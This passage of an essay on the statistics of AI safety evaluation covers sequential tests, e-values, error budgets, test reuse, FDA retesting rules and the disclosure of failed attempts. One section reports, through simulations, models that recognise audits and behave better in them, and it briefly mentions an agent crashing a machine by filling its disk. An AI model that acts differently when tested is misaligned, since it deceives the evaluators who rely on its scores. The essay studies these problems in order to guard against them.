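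In a 1969 paper, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied how fast the error grows. Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) lists the figures for normally distributed results and equally spaced checks.

| Checks | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Ten checks on one growing trial give a 19% chance of at least one false positive, compared with 40% for ten separate trials, because each check reuses the data from the one before. But the chance keeps rising as checks continue, and with unlimited data a false positive is certain.

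The simplest correction is to use a stricter significance threshold at each check. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, Pocock requires significance at the 1.58% level if there will be five checks and at about 1% if there will be ten. He applied this rule to data from a lymphoma trial, as though its organisers had planned five checks. The result at the last check was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1.58% level, and he called it interesting but inconclusive.

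Pocock's correction works only if the researchers decide the number of checks beforehand. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes a more flexible method called *alpha spending*. The researchers fix a schedule for how much of the allowed 5% error rate they may have spent by the time a given share of the data is in. They can then check whenever they like. Timing the checks to exploit a promising trend can at most double the error rate, and the increase is much smaller with the usual schedules.

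AI tests usually count yes-or-no outcomes, for which the error rate can grow more slowly at first. A table in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* shows that when researchers check after each pair of observations, ten checks raise the error rate only to 5.5%, but 100 checks raise it to 23%.

Suppose an evaluator accepts a model that gives harmful responses in 1% of trials and wants to reject one that does so in 5%. Any one of these tests, if chosen in advance, would limit false passes to 5%: no harmful responses in 59 trials, at most one in 93, at most two in 124, or at most three in 153. If the evaluator instead checks after every response and stops as soon as the model meets any of the four criteria, a model with a 5% rate will pass about 11% of the time.

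### Wald's test and the e-value

Wald's sequential test, which manufacturers used for quality control during the Second World War, allows a check after every observation. Each check compares a running likelihood ratio with fixed upper and lower limits.

In the example, the ratio starts at 1 and compares a harmful-response rate of 1% with a rate of 5%. A clean trial has probability 0.99 at the lower rate and 0.95 at the higher one, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042. A harmful response multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or one fifth.

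Suppose the evaluator passes the candidate when the ratio reaches 20 and fails it when the ratio drops below 0.1. A candidate with a 5% rate then passes about 4.6% of the time, and one with a 1% rate passes about 94% of the time. The test takes 63 trials on average for the worse candidate and 108 for the better one. A fixed-length test with similar error rates needs 153 trials.

Wald's test never became common in medicine. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this may be because the test can run indefinitely when the true value lies between the two hypotheses. This risk is modest here, since a candidate with a 2.5% rate would need roughly 130 trials on average. The risk grows when the acceptable and unacceptable rates are close together.

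The running ratio is also an example of an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that remains valid whenever testing stops. The reason is easiest to see as a bet. For a candidate with a 5% rate, the average multiplier per trial is

0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1

If many candidates with a 5% rate take the test, their average ratio stays at 1 however long the test lasts. This holds even if the evaluator stops testing each candidate when its ratio reaches 20. If more than 5% of them got that far, they alone would pull the average above 1. Each candidate therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even with no limit on the number of trials. The chance is even lower for candidates with higher rates, because their average multiplier is below 1.

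An e-value of 20 takes 73 clean trials in a row. Each harmful response adds about 39 to the number of clean trials required.

| Harmful responses so far | Trials needed if the length is fixed in advance | Trials needed for an e-value of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |
| 3 | 153 | 193 |

Rules that let testers stop at any time require extra trials. These trials add little work to an automated refusal test but much more to a test in which experts have to judge every answer.

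Rare harms are a bigger obstacle, because no stopping rule can make up for how little evidence each clean trial provides. If the acceptable rate were 0.01% and the unacceptable one 0.05%, reaching an e-value of 20 would take about 7,500 clean trials. Kaur calculates that when the dangerous rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the acceptable rate is half of it, even 100,000 clean trials can't shift the odds by a factor of two.

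Some statisticians reject the focus on error rates. In *Sequential Medical Trials*, Anscombe (1963) argued for the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence depends on how probable the data are under each hypothesis and not on why the researcher stopped. By this standard, optional stopping does no harm as long as the analysis includes every result. The e-value in the example is a likelihood ratio, so both camps can use it, but they differ over how high it should be. Someone who thinks only one candidate in ten is acceptable, and that the rest have a 5% rate, will be 69% confident that a candidate is acceptable after an e-value of 20 and will need an e-value of 81 to be 90% confident.

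Even a valid stopping rule leaves the reported score biased, because a test that stops on good results tends to stop at a lucky moment. The course text *Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulates drug trials with up to ten checks and a true effect of 0.35. Among the trials that reached significance, the average estimated effect was 0.53. Likewise, a candidate that passes after 73 trials without harm has an observed harm rate of zero, but its true rate could still be higher.

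### Sharing an error budget across attempts

If the evaluator reruns the test on the same candidate, the new trials continue the same running ratio. The ratio must restart at 1 for a new or altered candidate. If each candidate gets the full 5% allowance, a developer that submits one unacceptable candidate after another has a better than even chance of a false pass by the 14th. With no limit on attempts, it will almost certainly get one eventually.

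One solution is an *error budget*, a total permitted chance of a false pass that the evaluator divides among the attempts. If the total is 5%, the evaluator can give half of it to the first attempt, half of what is left to the second, and so on. The shares never add up to more than 5%, so the number of attempts needs no limit. To pass, an attempt needs an e-value of at least 1 divided by its share.

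| Attempt | Share of the budget | E-value needed | Clean trials in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 90 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 80 | 107 |
| 3 | 0.625% | 160 | 124 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 640 | 157 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 20,480 | 241 |

Each failure adds about 17 to the number of clean trials the next candidate needs. An evaluator who expects only a few attempts could instead divide the budget equally among them. With five attempts at 1% each, every attempt would need 112 clean trials, and the series would end after the fifth.

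Across the whole series, the chance that *any* unacceptable candidate passes is at most 5%. This guarantee holds even if the developer uses earlier failures to design later candidates, as long as each candidate faces fresh trials. But more than 5% of passes can still be false. If only one developer in 20 ever produces an acceptable candidate, and the other 19 keep submitting unacceptable ones, about half of all passes could be false.

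This rule raises the threshold, whereas McClellan's lowers it. McClellan's falling threshold applies to one unchanged candidate and counts all the earlier evidence against it. An error budget applies to new candidates, whose running ratios don't include their predecessors' failures. The rising requirement would only add unnecessary testing if the candidates were independent draws from a pool of known quality, but the evaluator usually doesn't know the pool's quality.

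The budget also has to cover tests that never reach a result. Otherwise, a developer could abandon any test that starts badly and begin another. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule in its Discovery Certification Protocol, which audits claims that an AI research agent has discovered something. The developer registers the task, model, stopping rule and analysis before the run, and every audit the developer starts, even if it is never completed, uses up part of a budget set in advance.

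The audit asks whether other agents can match the result without the first agent's experiments. In two cases based on real data, 96 fresh agents tried and none succeeded. If *α* is the allowed error and *n* the number of attempts, the upper limit on the success rate after *n* failures is

1 − *α*^(1/*n*) = 1 − 0.01^(1/96) = 4.7%

This is just under the 5% that the protocol allowed. It doesn't rule out a rare success, since a method that works 1% of the time would go undetected in 38% of such audits. Ning and colleagues ran the audits themselves and issued no formal certificates, which require an independent authority.

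Following such a rule can be frustrating. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) registered a plan to check whether cutting off internet access would make a grading system reject correct code. The system rejected none of the 59 programs that the change could have affected, but the true rejection rate could still be as high as 4.95%. Ruling out a rate of 3% would have required 99 programs. In a follow-up study, a reference solution that should always pass failed one of its three baseline runs. As their plan required, the researchers kept that task, did not rerun it, and recorded the whole follow-up as inconclusive.

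deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, compares three ways of budgeting for a system that leaves service and has to be certified again 24 times. The experiments are simulations and involve no real AI model. Each audit has 400 trials. On each occasion the system has a 70% chance of being acceptable, with a 2% failure rate, and otherwise fails at exactly the 5% limit.

| Rule | Chance of at least one false certificate | Share of acceptable systems certified |
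|---|---|---|
| Halve the budget each time | 1% | 21% |
| Allow the full 5% each time | 23% | 94% |
| Alpha-investing | 34% | 92% |

Halving prevents nearly all false certificates, but it also rejects most of the acceptable systems. After about the 15th audit, almost nothing passes. Much of the problem comes from fixing each audit at 400 trials. In the earlier example, where the test can continue past 400 trials, a candidate with a 1% rate would still pass its tenth attempt after about 400 trials on average, compared with about 150 on the first.

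*Alpha-investing* starts with a small budget, uses some of it on each audit, and regains some with every certificate. It aims to limit the proportion of certificates that are false, not the chance of ever issuing a false one. deVadoss thinks regulators may care more about the proportion. In this simulation, though, allowing the full 5% each time did slightly better on that measure too (1.6% against 2.7%). The advantage of alpha-investing is that its limit would still hold if most of the systems were bad. But it offers little to a developer whose candidates keep failing, because only certificates replenish the budget.

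A developer could escape any of these budgets by presenting its next attempt as a separate product. deVadoss therefore proposes that a regulator set one budget for the whole company and let the company divide it among its products. This would require the regulator to know about every attempt.

### Reusing the same questions

An error budget protects against false passes only if the questions are new. The e-value calculation assumes that an unacceptable candidate has at least a 5% chance of failing each trial, whatever happened in earlier trials. A candidate that has learned to refuse 107 test questions and little else will almost certainly reach an e-value of 80 on the retest, while still failing 5% of new requests. Requiring an e-value of 160 wouldn't help if the evaluator reached it by repeating the same questions.

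Hiding the questions doesn't fully solve the problem, because scores also reveal information about the answers. Suppose a contestant who knows none of the answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions submits 100 random answer sheets and sees only their scores. The best sheet will get about 54%. The contestant can raise this to about 60% by reversing every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then taking a majority vote on each question, but would still get 50% on new questions.

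*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack of this kind and proposes a defence. The proposed leaderboard announces a new score, rounded, only if a submission beats the previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best. With a margin of five percentage points, nearly all of the random answer sheets would get back the same number, so the contestant could not tell which ones to combine.

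*The Reusable Holdout*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), describes a different approach, in which the developer has its own questions and the evaluator has a secret set. When the developer submits a model, the evaluator compares its scores on the two sets. If they are close, the evaluator reports the score on the developer's own questions, which reveals very little about the secret ones. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised margin, the evaluator reports the secret score with random noise added and counts the disclosure towards a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the evaluator needs new questions.

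Both methods suit a developer that wants feedback during training. They let the developer reuse a test more times, but they make scores less precise and need large question sets. For a final release decision, using fresh questions is simpler.

In practice, reusing test data seems to have distorted scores less than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants could test themselves repeatedly against one set of data, and a separate set that the organisers used only once decided the winner. Results on the two sets usually agreed closely. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new version of a heavily used image-recognition test. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. The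 researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images, not to years of reuse.

This is reassuring about comparisons between models, but less so about pass thresholds, because an 11-point drop would fail a model that had passed by two points. The contestants also weren't training their models on the test questions, whereas language models may have been trained on them by accident because their training data includes so much of the internet. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports that some models scored several points lower on new questions written to match a popular arithmetic test, although the leading models showed little sign of the problem. Safety tests may be more vulnerable than any of these, because they are often small and a developer that fails one has a strong reason to train on what went wrong.

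A developer that wants to compare many candidates can also divide its prompts into two sets. *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) uses 4,000 prompts to propose, for each candidate, a minimum score that it should reach at least 90% of the time, then tests each proposal on 2,500 fresh prompts. With 24 candidates and a 5% error budget, the most convincing result must be significant at 5%/24, or about 0.2%. If it passes, the next must be significant at 5%/23, and so on until one fails. The developer releases the candidate with the highest certified minimum, or none if no certified minimum is high enough.

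Across 500 repeated trials, the chosen candidate's certified minimum was correct 96.4% of the time, against a target of 95%. The method certified nothing in 2.4% of trials. It covers candidates that exist before testing begins, so a developer that got no certificate and retrained its models would need new prompts and a new share of the budget to test again.

### Where the guarantees stop

These rules all limit false passes caused by chance, but none can fix a test that measures the wrong thing. The 96.4% in StepCOPS refers to scores from a jury of five AI models, and Shihab and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee safety for people. If the jury consistently overlooks one kind of harm, collecting more prompts will not reveal it.

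The rules don't help either when a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. If a model gives harmful responses 5% of the time in real use but only 1% of the time in tests, ten harmful responses in a thousand test trials would produce an e-value of more than 50 billion.

In another of deVadoss's simulations, even partial recognition of an audit makes false certificates more common. The limit on the failure rate is 5%, and the system's true rate is 6%, but it fails 60% less often when it recognises an audit. It gets a false certificate 0.2% of the time if it never recognises the audit, 9% if it recognises it half the time and 74% if it always does.

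deVadoss's remedy is to audit real use. Before any requests arrive, the auditor picks at random which ones to check and publishes the list in encrypted form, so that neither the model nor the developer can tell which they are and the auditor can't change the selection later. The model then has no audit to recognise. But someone independent must be able to judge the responses afterwards, and the model must already be in use, which is too late for a decision about whether to release it. Requests for help with a biological weapon are also so rare in ordinary use that a random sample might not contain any.

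## Must failed attempts be explained and disclosed, and is that enough?

A limit on false passes works only if every attempt counts towards it. A developer can get round the limit by blaming a failure on the test or by keeping the failure private. Drug manufacturers face the same temptation, because they must test every batch before selling it and lose money on each one they reject. The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) describes firms "testing into compliance", which means retesting a batch until it passes and then disregarding the failures without scientific justification.

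### The Barr case

FDA inspectors criticised testing at Barr Laboratories, an American drug company, in 1989, 1991 and 1992, often for the same faults. In 1992 the government asked a federal court to restrict the company's products. In *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc* (Wolin, 1993), the judge had to decide when a manufacturer may retest a failed batch.

Barr began by looking for a laboratory error. If it found none, two more analysts retested the same sample. If both retests passed, Barr averaged the three results and released the batch as long as the average was acceptable. For example, if a drug had to contain between 90% and 110% of its labelled strength, a first result of 89% would fail. But two retests at 91% would bring the average to just over 90%, so Barr would release the batch.

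The government argued, by contrast, that a single failing result was enough to reject a batch unless the company could show the result was invalid. Wolin called this extreme, since one bad tablet in a million would then cause the whole batch to be rejected. But he also rejected Barr's two-out-of-three rule. A company must start investigating before it retests. If it finds that the analyst made a mistake, a few retests can replace the original result. If it finds no cause, it needs many more retests. If the fault lies in the manufacturing, the first result was valid and retesting will not improve the drug. In every case, the company's written procedure must specify when testing ends.

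Wolin did not set a number of retests, which he considered a matter of scientific judgement. A footnote, based on an inspector's testimony, says that three passes out of four or five out of six can't overcome an unexplained failure, but seven out of eight possibly can. Those ratios make sense if good batches almost never fail. Suppose a good batch passes each test 99% of the time, a slightly weak one passes 50% of the time, and the errors are independent. A failure is then 50 times as likely for the weak batch as for the good one, while a pass is only about twice as likely for the good batch.

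| Results | Likelihood ratio in favour of a good batch |
|---|---|
| 2 passes out of 3 | 0.08 |
| 3 passes out of 4 | 0.16 |
| 5 passes out of 6 | 0.6 |
| 7 passes out of 8 | 2.4 |

In the standard AI example, safe candidates fail 10% of the time, and two passes and a failure provide as much evidence of safety as one pass. So an evaluator can't say how many passes outweigh a failure without knowing how often safe candidates fail.

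The government wanted Barr to recall 15 batches, and Wolin ordered it to recall 12. One batch of aspirin with codeine had failed because one of the first ten tablets tested contained only 64.8% of the labelled codeine, below the 75% minimum for any tablet. Barr tested fifty more, found them all acceptable and released the batch. But the test was meant to find variation between tablets, and the fifty good results didn't change the fact that one tablet was too weak. Similarly, if an AI model gives one very dangerous answer and then fifty harmless ones, the later answers show that the fault is uncommon but don't rule it out.

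Wolin let another batch stay on the market because Barr had documented the analyst's errors and repeated the test correctly. He also ordered Barr to stop distributing 24 products until it completed new studies of how it made them.

### What the FDA recommends now

The 2022 guidance isn't binding, but it explains how to comply with regulations that are. When a result falls outside the limits, the laboratory should keep the material it tested, if possible, while a supervisor checks the method, raw data, calculations and instruments. The company may invalidate the result only if it observes and documents an event that can reasonably explain the result, and even then it must keep the original data. The FDA adds that laboratory errors should be fairly rare, so a company that often attributes failed results to them has a separate problem to fix.

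If the laboratory finds no clear error, the company must widen the investigation to production records and other batches that may share the fault, even if it has already decided to reject the tested batch. This is good advice for AI developers too, because a developer that discards a failed candidate may train the next one on the same data, with the same flaw.

The company may also retest the original sample, often using a second analyst. It should fix the maximum number of retests in advance and not change that number in response to the results. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the last allowed retest, it must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation.

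The guidance warns against averaging a failure with later passes, because the average hides how widely the results vary. With a lower limit of 90%, results of 89, 90 and 91 average 90, and so do results of 80, 85 and 105. The first set suggests that the drug is close to the limit, while the second suggests that the test is unreliable.

An average can also hide differences in how one product performs across topics. Suppose an AI model must refuse at least 98% of hazardous requests, and the test covers ten topics equally. A model that refuses everything on nine topics but only 80% of requests about biological weapons will score 98% and pass.

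The FDA does accept averages that the written test method specified from the start. It objects to averaging that begins only after a failure.

The company must then report every result, passing or failing, and consider them all when it decides whether to release the batch. An outside laboratory that can't find a cause should give its customer all the results too. If a batch of an approved drug is already on sale when it fails, the company has three working days to alert the FDA, unless it shows within that time that the result was invalid.

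A company can still release a batch after a test failure it cannot explain. In the FDA's example, the first result is 89.5%, just below the limit of 90%, and seven retests all fall between 98.8% and 99.1%. The investigation finds no laboratory error, nothing unusual in production and no problems in the product's history. The company might reasonably conclude that the first result was wrong. Seven of the eight tests passed, as in Wolin's footnote, but the company also has substantial other evidence.

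### Throwing out a failed AI test

AI tests have their own equivalent of laboratory errors. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, suggests that some failures come from broken tasks or from the harness, the software that runs and grades the test. Counting these failures against a model is unfair, but looking for broken tasks only among the failures inflates the score, much as regrading only the near misses did in the exam example.

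Suppose a model must solve 70% of 500 tasks to pass, and it solves 340, or 68%. The developer checks the 160 failures and finds 20 tasks on which the grader rejected correct code. Without those tasks, the score is 340 out of 480, or 71%, and the model passes. But if someone checks the 340 successes just as carefully, they may find 20 tasks on which the grader accepted code that doesn't work. Without those tasks as well, the score is 320 out of 460, or 69.6%, and the model fails. Both sets of corrections are honest, but a developer who checks only the failures would make only the set that raises the score.

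The bias can be larger when the evaluator reruns the test. Suppose a close reading finds a small glitch in 80% of runs, and the glitches don't affect the results. In the standard example, 10% of unsafe candidates and 90% of safe ones pass a single run. An evaluator that searches for glitches only after a failure, and reruns the test whenever it finds one, will eventually pass 36% of the unsafe candidates and 98% of the safe ones. The likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 9 to 2.7, and the chance that a passing candidate is safe falls from 50% to 23%. If the evaluator also discarded passes with glitches, it would waste most of its runs, but the ratio would stay at 9.

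The rule should therefore be that an evaluator may discard a result only for a documented fault that would also have led it to discard a pass, and must then discard every result the fault affected. The evaluator must also look equally hard for faults in passes and failures, preferably before anyone has seen the scores. If checking every pass is impractical, it can check a random sample and estimate how many of the rest are faulty.

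The FDA applies a rule like this to laboratory instruments. An analyst may run a solution of known strength at intervals to check an instrument for drift. If the reading is wrong, the laboratory should set aside all the data from the suspect period, including the passes. An AI evaluator can likewise run a program known to be correct through the grader. If the grader rejects it, every score from the same period is in doubt. The reference solution in Ding and colleagues' follow-up study served this purpose.

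It can be hard to tell whether a run failed because of the test or the model. A power cut on the computer running the test isn't evidence about the model, but if an AI agent crashes the computer by filling the disk with useless files, the crash is part of the agent's performance. An evaluator that discards every crashed run will miss failures like this. Recording the cause of each crash lets someone else check the decision about whether to count the run.

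A limit on the number of repair rounds is useful, but faults can remain after the last one. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) uses AI agents to redo published studies in many different ways. One agent writes the code and another audits it, for up to four rounds. The code passes if the final audit finds no critical error. Serious errors that the auditor first notices after the first round can remain, and the researchers list those that do, so readers can judge how clean the pass was.

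### Publishing some of the failures

Even if the evaluator invalidates results fairly, it may withhold the valid failures. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) analyses how this affects the evidence when a researcher tries one analysis after another. A favourable result ends the search. After an unfavourable one, the researcher either publishes it and stops, with probability *q*, or keeps it private and tries again. If *q* is zero and the search has no limit, a favourable result is worthless as evidence, because every researcher eventually gets one.

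The same model shows how much partial disclosure helps. Suppose an evaluator can rerun a test on one candidate without limit. With the standard figures, an unsafe candidate ends up with a published pass with probability

0.1 / (1 − 0.9(1 − *q*))

and a safe one with probability

0.9 / (1 − 0.1(1 − *q*))

| Chance that a failure ends the search and becomes public | Chance that a passing candidate is safe |
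|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 25% | 26% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 100% | 50% |

If an evaluator publishes only half of its failures, a single pass therefore adds about a third less to a reader's confidence than it would if the evaluator published them all. The table's figures also depend on the reader knowing *q*, but a reader who sees one published failure may take it as proof that the evaluator publishes every failure.

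### Why private failures favour easy tests

Someone who can hide bad results will also choose tests differently. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) analyses a seller who doesn't know how good his product is. He privately picks a test, which may not produce a result he can prove to others. If the result is bad, he can say he has nothing to show. Buyers know he might be hiding a bad result, but they can't tell whether he is or which test he took.

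Suppose quality is evenly spread between 0 and 100, buyers pay what they expect the quality to be, and the test produces a result 75% of the time. In equilibrium, buyers pay 33 for a product with no published result, so the seller publishes any result that implies a quality above 33 and hides the rest. A certificate stating only that the product scored above 33 would bring the same average price as the detailed results, because the seller would publish all the good results anyway. If a pass/fail test is also cheaper or more likely to produce a result, sellers will use it.

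That threshold is too low to be very informative. In this example, a pass mark of 33 accounts for a third of the variation in quality, while a pass mark of 58 would account for 46%. But the seller won't choose 58 voluntarily. If buyers expected him to use the harder test, they would pay about 37 for a product with no result, because some fairly good products would have failed. He could then secretly take the easier test, publish a pass if he got one, and collect 37 if he didn't. This would raise his average income from 50 to about 52. Buyers foresee this, so he can't sustain the harder test.

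DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator could make prices more informative by setting a minimum standard for certificates. They also find that a monopoly certifier would set a higher standard than sellers choose for themselves in order to maximise its revenue from test fees, but fewer sellers would take the test.

An AI developer is in a similar position when it decides which evaluations to describe in a system card. If a test is missing, readers can't tell whether the developer skipped it, ran out of time or failed it. The theory predicts that developers will prefer to report that a model "met the threshold", and that the threshold will be low. The theory fits less well when the developer already has a good idea of the result. DeMarzo and colleagues find that sellers with good private information may choose a harder test to set themselves apart, so publishing a demanding test can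 be a good sign.

Requiring developers to publish all their failures could also backfire if testing is optional, because a developer can avoid a bad result by not running the test. Drug companies can't do this, since regulations require them to test every batch. A duty to disclose therefore needs a list of tests that every developer must run.

### When a favourable check costs almost nothing

Economists often support a finding with robustness checks, which repeat the analysis with different data, variables or methods. The checks used to take time, so it was hard to run hundreds and report only the favourable ones. In a 2026 working paper, Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres argue that AI agents have removed this obstacle.

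In *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, Sekeres sets out a simplified version of the argument. An author runs *n* checks and shows the editor some favourable ones. The editor should ask how likely the author was to find that many favourable checks if the claim were false. Suppose the claim has a 50% chance of being true. Each check favours it 80% of the time if true and 20% if false, independently of the others. The editor requires five favourable checks.

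| Checks the author ran | Chance of finding five if the claim is false | Chance that a claim with five is true |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 3% | 97% |
| 20 | 37% | 73% |
| 50 | 98% | 50% |

The five checks look the same in every row, but by the last row they are worthless because an author could produce them for almost any claim. To keep the evidence strong, the number of checks required has to grow with the number the author can run.

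The blogger dyb, in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, summarises Fishman and Sekeres's estimates. An AI agent reproduced a paper's main analysis in 14 minutes, about 1/172 of the 40 hours taken by the fastest human reanalysis in a replication project. The median paper in their sample reported 50 analyses. If all analyses became that much faster, a journal would have to require about 7,000 analyses per paper to keep false findings at 5% of accepted papers.

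dyb does not propose that anyone should demand 7,000 checks. It uses the calculation to show that counting favourable checks no longer works. The direction of the result is much more certain than the number. The cost ratio rests on a single timing with one company's models, and a more cautious estimate is 1/103. The sample was 103 papers from one economic association's journals, nearly all observational studies.

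The same argument applies to the evaluations in a system card. Automated tests of AI models are already cheap to run, so a fixed number of good results chosen by the developer is weak evidence unless readers know how many tests the developer ran. Testing private variants of a model on a public leaderboard creates the same problem.

### Tests that the evaluator draws

Sekeres's remedy is for the author and editor to first agree on a list of reasonable checks. The editor then picks some at random after the author has submitted the paper. In the example above, one favourable check drawn this way raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 80%, and three raise it to 98%. The number of checks the author ran privately makes almost no difference, because the author couldn't choose which ones the editor would draw.

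A fixed number of random checks provides only limited evidence, so an important decision may need many. The list of checks must also exist before anyone knows the results. If the author can write it afterwards, the editor will be choosing at random from checks the author already expects to pass.

Sekeres thinks a third weakness is harder to fix. Suppose the editor runs all ten checks on the list and accepts a claim if at least six are favourable. A false claim then passes only 0.6% of the time. But an author who can privately examine 100 false claims has about a 47% chance of finding at least one that will pass. An AI developer with many candidates is in the same position, even if the final test is thorough.

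*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) proposes that journals try something similar. The editor would have AI agents reanalyse a paper while human referees read it, and would show the referees the few choices that change the conclusion. The referees would still decide which of those choices were sensible. Authors might object to a journal sending unpublished data to an AI company, and the agents also make mistakes. Outside evaluators of AI models face a similar confidentiality problem, because they need access to an unreleased model and may not want the developer to see their questions.

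### What a log of attempts would add

AI developers and their testers have begun to disclose some earlier results. SecureBio published its results for both GPT-6.2 variants, with and without the full production safeguards. Without the early results, readers would have seen only a pass and wouldn't have known that one layer of protection had failed. To judge the repair, they would also need to know how many configurations OpenAI tried in the week between the two tests.

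Other disclosures are thinner. Outsiders still lack GPT-6.1's scores and a count of the rounds of testing and retraining behind Claude 4.

A log of attempts would fill these gaps. For each attempt, it would record the candidate, the test version, the threshold, the result, any reason for discarding that result, and what the developer changed before trying again. The developer would make each entry when a test starts, so that abandoned tests are recorded too. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) tried this on a smaller scale with AI agents that searched for better ways to combine economic forecasts. He logged the whole search, then tested the results on data that the agents had not used. The log shows how much searching went into a result, and the held-out data help to show whether the improvement is real.

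A large developer may test a model thousands of times during training, so a full log would be enormous. It could also reveal trade secrets or dangerous test questions. The developer could instead publish the number of attempts and the main results, and let an independent auditor read the rest. A developer could still run a trial outside the log and call it debugging. Such trials would be harder to hide if the test could run only on a system that the auditor controls.

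A log of earlier attempts is still necessary when the evaluator draws the tests. Those tests don't depend on the developer's honesty about earlier attempts, but the attempts still affect how much confidence a fresh pass deserves. In the example of the good and bad pools, five earlier failures cut the chance that a passing candidate is safe from 75% to 25%. Suppose the evaluator then gives the passing candidate a fresh test with the same error rates, and it passes again. The chance that it is safe rises to 96% if there were no earlier failures, but only to 75% if there were five. If the developer hides the five failures, readers will believe the chance is 96%, but the candidate would have to pass another fresh test to reach that figure.

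## What could bind an evaluator to its threshold?

A log of attempts would show that a developer had lowered its threshold, but it wouldn't stop the developer from doing so. Several other devices might, depending on who can waive the threshold, what they would lose by waiving it, whether outsiders would see the waiver, and whether the developer could take its model to a more lenient evaluator instead.

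Economic theory often assumes that commitments will be kept. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, describe developers' safety policies as "a public commitment" that links evaluation scores to permission to deploy, and assume that the developer will follow the rule. Real policies are weaker commitments because developers can revise them.

### Publishing the rule before the results

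Before it has any results, a developer can publish its threshold, its test and the consequence of failing. This takes little effort, and it lets others see if the developer later changes them. The developer has to publish all three, because it could otherwise keep the threshold but make the test easier or the consequence milder.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how specific a published rule can be. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it as a template for developers. A model reaches the template's threshold for cyberattacks if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. The template lists the protections a developer needs before it trains such a model and the further ones it needs before release. An outsider with the challenges could check whether a developer had followed the rule. If the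 challenges must stay secret, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that reveals nothing about their content but no longer matches if anyone changes them.

The developer can still waive a published rule whenever it likes, and the only penalty is damage to its reputation. There is no penalty if nobody notices, and Zhu found that developers' own accounts of their revisions left out about 30% of the material changes.

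A duty to give reasons helps more if inadequate reasons can be rejected. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications. For example, developers may assume that if a model can't do the test tasks, it can't do the dangerous task those tasks stand for, or that testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. Under the proposal, development should stop if a justification is inadequate.

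The list of assumptions is meant to expose weak tests, but it could also limit changes to a threshold. A developer that wanted to change a threshold after a failure would have to show which declared assumption had turned out to be false, not just say that the test was too strict. Even then the failure would not become a pass, because a false assumption is a reason to stop. The drawback is that a lot of work might stop. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can yet justify several of these assumptions, particularly for AI systems that might cause harm on their own initiative.

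### Giving the decision to someone else

In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed a way around the inflation problem that Kydland and Prescott had described. A government tempted to create surprise inflation can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. The banker keeps inflation low by preference, so nobody has to rely on a promise.

The same idea can work for a pass threshold. In the earlier example, quick work gives 85% confidence that a system is safe and careful work gives 95%. The evaluator announces a threshold of 90%, but it will actually accept 83% because delay lowers its payoff by 0.6. The developer therefore works quickly. Suppose the evaluator hands the decision to someone else.

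| Who decides | Lowest confidence they accept |
|---|---|
| Someone with the evaluator's own preferences | 83% |
| Someone who bears half the cost of delay | 89% |
| Someone who thinks an unsafe approval costs 9 instead of 4 | 90% |
| Someone who bears none of the cost of delay | 95% |

Anyone but the first would turn down the quick system, so the developer would work carefully from the start. But an evaluator can be too strict. Someone who loses nothing from delay would send back a system at 94% to gain one more percentage point, although everyone else would gain 0.05 from the improvement and lose 0.6 from the delay. Someone who is more afraid of harm would refuse a system at 88% that nobody could improve, although approving it would be worth 0.4. Rogoff found a similar limit. The best central banker cares more about inflation than the public does, but one who cared about nothing else would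 do too little to soften a recession.

An independent evaluator can care about delay, as long as it loses less from delay than the developer does. A safety team whose members hold shares in the company may not meet this condition. The developer must also be unable to take back the decision. If the chief executive can overrule or dismiss the evaluator, the developer can still waive the threshold, though dismissing the evaluator publicly would embarrass the company.

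### Choosing and paying the evaluator

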